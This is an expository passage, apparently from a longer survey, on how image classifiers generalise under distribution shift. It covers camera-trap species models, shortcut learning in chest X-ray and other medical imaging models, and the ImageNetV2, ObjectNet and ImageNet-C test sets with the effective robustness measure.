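| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

ViT is a vision transformer, a newer design that compares distant parts of a picture directly, and CLIP is a version trained to match pictures with captions. Shuffling small tiles did the most damage to each of the 12 networks in the study. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape rather than texture, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance.

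The disagreement arises partly because the tests measure different things. The cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when two cues point to different answers, while the suppression test measures how much accuracy drops when one cue is weakened and nothing contradicts the others. A network may classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant and still recognise an ordinary cat with smoothed fur by its ears, eyes and outline.

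Geirhos and colleagues also define texture and shape differently from Burgert and colleagues. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture crowded with bottles as a "bottle texture", even though each bottle has a shape. A network that recognised the bottles in such a picture would be relying on texture by their definition, but on local shape by Burgert and colleagues' definition.

The suppression test also has a weakness, because it does not weaken the cues equally. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the fine detail in a picture, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape information, so one would expect shuffling to reduce accuracy more. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet, and the researchers acknowledge that such side effects may influence the results. Even so, each tile is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its texture,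 so a network that used texture alone should have performed fairly well, but the ResNet-50 with basic training kept only 28% of its accuracy.

Together, the experiments support the more modest claim that the convolutional networks of 2018 depended more on small-scale detail than people do. They also depended more on texture, since smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and people's by only 2%. There is much less support for the idea that convolutional networks have a built-in preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues themselves attributed the preference to the training data rather than the architecture.

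The most useful cue also depends on the task. Removing colour substantially reduced the networks' performance on most of the medical image datasets that Burgert and colleagues tested. The networks relied on texture much more for aerial and satellite images than for everyday photographs, which is often reasonable because a ploughed field, for example, can be recognised by its texture.

### Camera traps in 2025 and 2026

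Wildlife researchers soon changed how they used these models. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, noted that accuracy sometimes collapsed in a new region because both the backgrounds and the species were unfamiliar. They proposed using a general detector to find animals of any species and a classifier, trained on a smaller set of local pictures, to name them. This uses the earlier finding that detection carries over to new places better than classification.

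According to *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), the standard first step is now a detector called MegaDetector, which discards empty frames and marks the animals. A classifier then works on the cropped pictures. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) describes a system in which this classifier is SpeciesNet, combined with software that can give a label at any level from kingdom to species. Other groups adapt an existing classifier to their own region. *DeepFaune New England* adapted a European model and reports 97% accuracy on 24 North American species and groups. Detectors can still mistake background objects for animals, and *GreenCrossingAI* (2025), an account of one research group's system, mentions this happening with rocks and branches.

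Testing has also changed, but less. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (2019) started a series of competitions on how well models transfer to new places, and WILDS, a benchmark for methods meant to withstand distribution shift, later added the camera-trap task. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the original 2018 pictures, pairing them with pictures from the Serengeti to study the effect of changing continents.

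Many published models still lack such a test. Alsini (2026) reviewed 201 journal articles in *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* and found that 62% evaluated a model beyond its training data, a share that has not risen since 2020. The review left out conference papers, where computer vision researchers publish much of their work, so the share for the whole field may be different. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) presents a model for British mammals that scores well, but states that the scores do not show how the model would do at a new site, because such models "learn the cameras as much as the animals".

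When researchers did test models in other places, the results varied widely. Alsini reports losses from 6 to nearly 70 points, though each study used its own measure. *From pixels to conservation*, another review, gives 60% to 70% accuracy for Serengeti-trained models in other African ecosystems, compared with 96.6% on Serengeti pictures. But *Two-Stage Wildlife Event Classification for Edge Deployment* describes a puma classifier that was trained in New Mexico and did well in California. Its training pictures came from 11 brands of camera, and it classified only cropped images of animals. Pumas also look much the same in both states, so this was one of the easier transfers.

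The largest recent test covers 546 cameras on several continents. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a model that was trained on pictures of a huge range of organisms and can name over 800,000 species. They gave it cropped pictures of animals and a list of the species expected at each camera, but no training pictures from the site. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162. Accuracy would probably be somewhat lower on a biologist's unsorted pictures, because the list and the cropping make the task easier and the researchers had dropped pictures in which the detector was unsure of the animal.

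Training the model further on pictures from the site can make it less accurate. Jeon and colleagues trained on all the pictures a camera had taken so far and tested on the next period, usually a month. In their detailed results for 20 cameras, average accuracy fell from 75.8% without local training to 53.2% with it. Some species had hardly appeared in the training pictures, and by the next period both the scenery and the mix of animals had changed. Adjusting only a small part of the model and giving rare species more weight raised the average to 82.2%. It is still hard to predict whether the model will do well at a new camera without local training, and the researchers list this among the open questions.

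## From 2018: medical imaging models in new hospitals and clinics

Like a camera-trap site, each hospital has its own equipment, habits and mix of cases. Researchers tested most medical imaging models of the 2010s only on held-out images from the hospitals that supplied the training data. External validation is a harder test because it uses data from an institution that supplied none of the training data. When a group of researchers tried it on chest X-rays in 2018, they knew of no earlier study that had externally validated neural networks in radiology.

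### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a standard network on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and made sure that no patient's X-rays appeared in both the training and test data. They used the Indiana X-rays only for external testing.

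The results below are AUCs. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

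Each single-hospital model did worse at the other large hospital than at its own. Neither did clearly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so those scores are uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction.

The model trained on both hospitals scored highest of the three on the pooled test set, with an AUC of 0.931, but at each hospital separately it did about as well as the model trained there alone. Its high pooled score came largely from a difference between the hospitals. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Most of the pooled X-rays with pneumonia were from Mount Sinai, and most of those without it were from NIH. Zech and colleagues found that ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, using no information about the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

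A network could only use such a rule if it could tell where an X-ray came from. The researchers therefore trained one to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, because the tokens differed between hospitals. But the network could also identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

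The same thing happened within Mount Sinai, where a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one set of images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand. A model built for one hospital can therefore learn a shortcut from that hospital's routines.

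None of this proves that the pneumonia models used the hospital as a cue. To test that, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
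| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on internal tests, but it did no better in Indiana. The models trained on uneven sets may have done worse there than the model trained on the balanced set, though with 39 cases the difference could be chance.

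The hospitals also differed in what counted as pneumonia. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays marked a case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two sources were stricter. Some of the drop in performance between hospitals may therefore come from this difference in what the label meant (concept shift) rather than from shortcuts.

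### COVID-19 X-rays

When the pandemic began, researchers needed X-rays of COVID-19 patients quickly and used whatever they could find. They often combined a small public collection of COVID-19 images, many cut out of scientific papers, with a large collection of pre-pandemic X-rays. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis. Joseph Janizek, who helped investigate the resulting models, told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, that a system trained this way can learn to recognise datasets instead of disease. Such a system is doing the same task as in Torralba and Efros's naming game, which was to identify the dataset an image came from.

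In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this kind from 408 COVID-19 X-rays and NIH's 112,120 older ones. The models did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish data and tested on the first collection showed a similar loss, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from one region and one research team.

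The researchers first checked whether model size or the labels could explain the gap. Simpler networks did no better on the new data, so model size was not the cause. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs, which would make the Spanish images harder to classify. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients whose radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

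The researchers then used three methods to look for the cues, including saliency maps. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left-right markers, arrows drawn on the images, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm.

A saliency map shows where a cue is, but not which of its features matter. So DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they were indistinguishable from positive ones, and vice versa. To make an X-ray look positive, the network made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does, but it also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders. The classifiers' predictions reliably changed on the altered images.

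The third test was the most direct because it changed one thing at a time. The researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images chosen as demonstrations, so they show that the model used the cues but not how much it used them on a typical patient.

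DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease. They also warned that external validation can miss shortcuts that work in many hospitals. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back, about as well at a new hospital as at the one it was trained on. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a model can pass the external test without having learned much about how the disease appears in the lungs.

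Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for every paper released between January and early October 2020 that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 from chest images or predict its course. They found 2,212 papers, kept 415 after a first screening and examined 62 in detail. They concluded that none of the models had potential clinical use.

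Many papers failed screening because they were badly documented, which doesn't show that their models were bad. The papers that passed had more serious problems. In a 2020 preprint of the review, which covered 61 papers, Roberts and colleagues found that 29 of the 37 deep-learning papers had no external validation. Some studies used children as the healthy comparison group, so a model could have scored well by telling children from adults. One team claimed an external test on a public dataset without realising that the dataset already contained their training data.

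Few patients seem to have come to harm from this. Imaging Technology News reports evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the faulty models, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

### Chest drains and hidden subgroups

Some shortcuts come from treatment. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. Many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" therefore show a patient who already has a drain. The drain is easy to see, while the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung can be very hard to see.

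In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that most of the pneumothorax X-rays in their data contained chest drains, and that their model did far worse on those without drains than it did overall. Patients without drains most need the diagnosis because nobody has treated them yet.

An average can hide this. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, and a model finds 76 of those 80 but only 8 of the other 20. It finds 84% of all cases, but would find only about 40% in an emergency department, where almost nobody has a drain yet.

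The study's title calls this hidden stratification, which means that a class contains unlabelled subgroups and the model does badly on one of them. Drains are only one possible reason. The researchers found the same pattern when a subgroup was rare, had faint visual signs or had less accurate labels. These failures don't always matter to patients. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, the model did badly on degenerative disease, which seldom surprises a doctor or needs urgent treatment.

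External validation may not reveal the problem, because hospitals everywhere treat a pneumothorax with drains. Zech and colleagues similarly noted that models that exploit common medical practice may transfer well and still be of little use. Scoring each subgroup separately does reveal the problem, but someone has to go through the images and record who has a drain.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related weakness in newer models, whose average accuracy hides failures on particular findings. Many chest X-ray labels come from written reports and may describe a patient after treatment, so the researchers repeated their main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

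### Diabetic eye screening in Thailand

So far the models had worked on stored images that someone had already judged good enough to include, whereas a clinic has to take the images before a model can analyze them.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor et al., 2020) studied a Google system in 11 clinics in Thailand. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness if untreated. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who might take weeks to reply. The system could assess a picture within minutes, and in earlier tests on stored images it had performed as well as specialists.

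In the first months of use, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to assess. A good photograph requires a dark room so that the pupil widens, but most of the clinics had no room they could darken. Under the study's rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. This frustrated the nurses, who could sometimes see that the eye in a rejected photograph was healthy. Slow internet connections added to the delays.

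A score computed only on usable photographs excludes the patients whose photographs the system rejected. Rejecting a blurred photograph is still safer than guessing, and the rejections don't show that the system misread the photographs it accepted.

A later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), measured the system's accuracy in routine use for 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the system's sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition that it detects) was 91.4%, and its specificity (the share of patients without the condition that it correctly clears) was 95.4%. Retina specialists who read the same pictures had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity as the system. The network could therefore read Thai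 patients' eyes accurately, although the practical obstacles in the first study were real.

### External tests in 2025 and 2026

External validation is still uncommon. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) examined 213 studies published since 2018. The studies that classified tumours had an average AUC of 0.960, but only 18.8% of all the studies had done external validation. None reported how much performance fell with noise, lower resolution or a change of data source.

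When researchers do test models on external data, performance usually drops, but the size of the drop varies a lot. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier review of 86 deep-learning algorithms, in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 of AUC. In their own review, they found only six recent studies that met their criteria, with a median loss of about 0.03.

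| Scan | Sensitivity, internal → external | Specificity, internal → external |
|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | 87.9% → 83.4% | 87.2% → 91.2% |
| Prostate MRI | 96% → 95% | 68% → 67% |
| Nasopharynx MRI | 79.5% → 74.3% | 91% → 92.8% |
| Neck CT | 85% → 86% | 94% → 70% |

The last row, which people tend to quote, covers a model for detecting neck fractures. On external patients, the model kept its sensitivity, but its false alarm rate among people without a fracture rose from 6% to 30%. The external patients were older, and age changes how the spine looks. This was also the smallest of the six studies, with 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, and the only one the reviewers rated at high risk of bias in how it chose patients.

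Suleman and colleagues' figures barely support their conclusion that specificity falls most in new hospitals, since specificity rose and sensitivity fell in two of the four studies. A model that misses more disease and raises fewer false alarms may still rank patients nearly as well as before, but give them all lower scores. In that case, the hospital can recover much of the loss by choosing a new threshold using data from local patients.

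A model's performance can drop even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from the same institution, gathered over overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue, which laboratories stain and scan differently. Several groups have trained foundation models (models that others adapt to many tasks) on huge numbers of these scans, hoping the variety would make these differences harmless. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models. They checked whether images that a model treats as similar tend to show the same type of tissue or come from the same medical centre. All ten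 models encoded the centre strongly, and only one encoded the biology more strongly, by a small margin. Like Zech's hospital test, this shows that models could use the centre as a shortcut. How much harm that does depends on whether the centre predicts the diagnosis in the data used to adapt the model.

### A retinal model that knew its patients

Vasilev, Savchenko and colleagues trained a network on 20,351 eye photographs to recognise 15 conditions (*Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, 2026). On held-out photographs, its AUC was between 0.95 and 0.997 for every condition, but on 68 cases from ordinary clinical practice, it gave the right answer for only 64.7%.

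Those two figures aren't directly comparable, since AUC measures how well a model ranks patients for one disease and accuracy measures the share of final answers that are correct. A fairer comparison is the share of healthy eyes that the model classified as healthy, which was 93% in the internal test and 57% (20 of 35 eyes) in the clinic. The clinic sample is small, but a fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

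The researchers name patient-level leakage as the first cause. They had split the collection by image, so photographs of one person could be in both the training and test sets. Many photographs had no patient names, so the researchers used the pattern of blood vessels in the retina, which is unique and stable, to group pictures that probably showed the same eye. When they kept each group entirely in either the training set or the test set, the average AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.934 and the average F1 score fell from 0.931 to 0.623.

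F1 can fall much further than AUC when a disease is rare. If 20 of 4,000 photographs show the disease and 5% of the others score higher than those 20, the AUC is still 0.95, but catching all 20 cases also produces about 200 false alarms. On the stricter split, the conditions with the fewest training pictures did worst, with F1 scores between 0.32 and 0.42. The AUC for glaucoma, which had far more pictures, was still 0.995.

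Vasilev and colleagues name prevalence shift as the second cause. Healthy eyes made up 21% of the internal test set and 51% of the clinical cases. They estimate that this alone lowered accuracy by 8 to 12 points, which looks too high. In the clinic, the model was right for 57% of healthy eyes and about 73% of diseased ones. At those rates, its accuracy on the internal test's mix of patients would have been about 69%, so the change in mix explains perhaps five points. It also can't explain why the model recognised a smaller share of healthy eyes in the clinic.

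They also suggest that unfamiliar cameras played a part, but elsewhere they state that the 68 cases came from the same institution and devices as the training data. The test was therefore not external validation, and results might well have been worse at a new hospital.

Leakage is easy to introduce by accident, even when researchers are trying to remove shortcuts. In *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalised a chest X-ray network during training when it paid more attention to the background than to the lungs. Its F1 score rose from 0.899 to 0.931. But before dividing the images into training and test halves, they balanced the classes by adding flipped, rotated and blurred copies of the rarer images, which turned 1,345 X-rays of viral pneumonia into 5,000. Unless they kept all copies of each X-ray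 in the same half, many test images were altered versions of training images. The training and test images also came from the same mixture of hospitals and older datasets, much like the collections that misled the first COVID-19 models.

### How many alarms are right

As with the bruised apples, a smaller share of a model's alarms is right when fewer patients are ill. The share of patients who are ill can differ enormously even between parts of one hospital. If *p* is this share, then:

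share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The table below is for a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The first two rows use the shares of diseased eyes in Vasilev and colleagues' internal test and in their clinic. The third row is for a screening programme in which one person in twenty is ill.

| Share of patients who are ill | Right alarms per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Share of alarms that are right |
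|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 711 | 21 | 97% |
| 49% | 441 | 51 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |

A developer who tested this model only on the first group could truthfully report that 97% of its alarms were right, but at a screening clinic two in three would be wrong.

Zech and colleagues set the threshold of their NIH-trained model to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases at each site. Its specificity was similar at Mount Sinai (21%) and in Indiana (18%), but 40% of the X-rays it flagged at Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% in Indiana, where 1% of all the X-rays showed pneumonia.

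Breast cancer screening is even harder by this measure, because only about six women in a thousand have a cancer that screening finds. If a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity worked alone, only about one in twenty of its alarms would be correct. The MASAI trial in Sweden instead used a commercial AI system to support radiologists. The system scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms while two read the high-risk ones. It also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists decided whom to call back. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

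*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancers detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it. The share of screened women who were called back but did not have cancer was almost the same (1.5% with AI and 1.4% without), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. This is much stronger evidence than an AUC on stored images, because the trial measured what happened to patients when a clinic used the system. However, it tested one AI system in one Swedish region, with radiologists making the final decision, so a hospital with different scanners or procedures would still need to check its own results.

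## 2019 to 2021: new test sets and how the accuracy gap is measured

Studies of camera traps and hospitals are hard to compare because each has its own task and models. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups built new test sets for ImageNet classifiers. They could run hundreds of existing models on these sets without retraining, to measure how accuracy on familiar pictures relates to accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

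### ImageNetV2

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examines whether years of competition had inflated ImageNet scores. Most researchers developed and tested their models on the same 50,000 validation images, so they may have picked settings that happened to suit those images. To check, Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

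The researchers searched Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw grids of 48 pictures and clicked on those that showed a given class. The share of workers who clicked on a picture is its selection frequency. The grids also contained original validation images, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for both old and new pictures. They chose ten new pictures per class with the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones, and removed mislabelled pictures by hand.

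The table shows top-1 accuracy for some of the models. The last row is a method from before neural networks took over.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 → 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |
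| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 → 65 |

All the models lost between 10 and 14 points of accuracy. The top-5 accuracy of the best model fell from 96% to 90%, about the level of the 2013 contest winner. Sampling error can't explain these drops, since with 10,000 pictures it is at most about one point in either direction.

Tuning to the old images doesn't explain it well either. If it were the cause, newer models, which had the most opportunity for such tuning, should have improved less on the new pictures than on the old ones. In fact they improved slightly more. The accuracies lie close to a straight line:

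new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each extra point on ImageNet therefore came with about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2. In a parallel experiment on CIFAR-10, each extra point on the original test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't rule out tuning that inflated every model's score by the same amount.

They suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder, and made two more test sets from the same pool to see how much the choice of pictures mattered. When they took only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on ImageNet. When they took the ten most frequently selected pictures in each class, it was 2.1 points higher. The researchers checked the labels in all three sets, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points across them, about as much as it did between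 the best and worst networks tested, leaving out AlexNet and a few others of similar accuracy.

### A bias in the selection of pictures

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes a subtle flaw in the original matching. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so luck had a large effect on the measured selection frequency. A picture that 60% of all workers would select may easily get eight clicks out of ten.

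Chance affected the click counts of old and new pictures equally. But ImageNet's builders had already removed unclear pictures, while the new Flickr candidates included many of them. A new picture with eight clicks was therefore more likely than an old one with the same count to be an unclear picture that had received extra clicks by chance. This effect, called regression to the mean, made ImageNetV2 harder than intended.

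Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per picture. The average was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas the earlier measurements had put ImageNetV2 slightly ahead (73% to 71%). They also repeated the original selection using only five workers' answers per picture, and the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise were the cause.

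They then estimated how models would do on a version of ImageNetV2 with correctly matched frequencies. Reweighting the pictures by the new measurements cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. The new measurements were also noisy, though less so, and a standard correction for this reduced the gap to 4.6 points. A fuller statistical model of the noise gave a gap of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

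So about 8 of the original 12 points probably come from pictures that are less obvious examples of their class. This explanation doesn't change the scores, and ResNet-152 still misclassifies a third of ImageNetV2. People can recognise the pictures, however. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets. Perhaps hurried workers and neural networks both do best on typical views, while careful people can also recognise less typical ones.

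### ObjectNet

Recht and colleagues tried to change as little as possible, whereas Barbu and colleagues (2019) deliberately varied the background, object rotation and viewpoint in ObjectNet. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), Mechanical Turk workers used a phone app to take ObjectNet's 50,000 pictures of everyday objects in 313 categories. Researchers can test ImageNet classifiers on the 113 categories that are also in ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues reported accuracies about 40 to 45 points below those on ImageNet.

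Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many of the photographs show several objects, so a classifier may name an object other than the labelled one. He cropped the photographs to a box around the labelled object and ran the classifiers on the crops. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole photographs.

With Borji's own code, cropping improved accuracy by 20 to 30 points. His results on whole pictures were lower than Barbu and colleagues', possibly because he did not average predictions over altered copies of each picture, so this larger figure overstates how much of the reported drop cropping recovers. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) finds that even if cropping added a generous 25 points to Barbu and colleagues' best results, it would not close the gap. On the more cautious estimate, about 25 to 35 points remain.

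This comparison probably still understates the accuracy gap a little, because it uses cropped pictures from ObjectNet but uncropped ones from ImageNet. Cropping would probably help on ImageNet too, as it did at both old and new camera-trap sites, partly because it enlarges the object. The crops also depend on boxes drawn by people, which a robot in a kitchen would not have.

Object detectors, which find the box themselves, also do much worse on ObjectNet. In *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, the EfficientDet detector has an average precision of 51.2 on COCO, a standard detection benchmark, and 23.9 on ObjectNet. For large objects alone, its score falls from 64.8 to 24.7, so small objects aren't the main reason for the drop. Average precision is only roughly comparable between datasets, but that is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

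### Corrupted, filtered and painted pictures

Another way to make a test set is to alter existing pictures. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) took ImageNet's validation images and added noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, or digital damage such as heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Because each altered picture can be compared with its original, any loss of accuracy must come from the alteration. Taori and colleagues found that ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of the clean images correctly but averaged 41.6% over a slightly larger collection of such corruptions.

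The published ImageNet-C files are JPEG images, so each picture has compression damage as well as the named corruption. This can affect accuracy noticeably, so Taori and colleagues also applied many of the corruptions in memory, without saving the results as JPEGs.

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded labelled pictures from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and other sources, and kept only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. ResNet-50's low score on them therefore does not measure how often it fails in normal use.

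Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 did hardly better than guessing on ImageNet-A. Above that point, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Pictures chosen because one network gets them wrong may therefore be hard mostly for networks like it. Something similar happened with Swag, a language test built by the same kind of filtering. When Swag was released, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

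ImageNet-A, like ObjectNet, is difficult partly because its pictures contain clutter or small objects. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), cropping the pictures by hand raised the accuracy of one of the best models from 44.7% to 59.6%.

ImageNet-R tests whether a network still recognises an object in another medium. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes it as 30,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroidery and toys. Another test set uses photographs that blind people took with their phones, where the object is often blurred or partly outside the frame.

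### Effective robustness

A model may score higher on one of these sets because it copes better with the change, or just because it makes fewer mistakes everywhere. Taori and colleagues separated these explanations with a measure they called effective robustness, and applied it to 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions.

They started with 78 standard models, trained only on ImageNet's usual training set and without any special method for coping with shift. For each new test set, they fitted a line that predicts a model's accuracy there from its accuracy on ImageNet. A straight line fits better if one first transforms the accuracies with the logit function:

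logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. This makes sense because going from 98% to 99% accuracy removes half of a model's remaining errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes only one in fifty.

Let β(*x*) be the accuracy that the line predicts on the new set for a model with ImageNet accuracy *x*, after converting back from logits. The effective robustness ρ of a model *f* is then

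ρ(*f*) = accuracy of *f* on the new set − β(accuracy of *f* on ImageNet)

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however large its drop in accuracy.

For ImageNetV2, the results that Taori and colleagues and Recht and colleagues published imply a line of roughly

logit β(*x*) = 0.910 · logit(*x*) − 0.473

ResNet-152 has an ImageNet accuracy of 78.3%, and the logit of 0.783 is about 1.28. Multiplying by 0.910 and subtracting 0.473 gives about 0.70, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 66.7%. Its actual accuracy on ImageNetV2 was 67.0%. The table compares it with EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), a much larger network trained on 300 million extra images.

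| | ResNet-152 | EfficientNet-L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 78.3% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy on ImageNetV2 | 67.0% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy predicted by the line | 66.7% | 79.7% |
| Drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 11.3 points | 7.5 points |
| Effective robustness | 0.3 points | 1.1 points |

EfficientNet-L2's accuracy fell 3.8 points less than ResNet-152's. The line predicts about 3 of those points from EfficientNet-L2's higher accuracy, and only 0.8 reflect a difference in effective robustness. ResNet-152's effective robustness of 0.3 points is too small to be meaningful.

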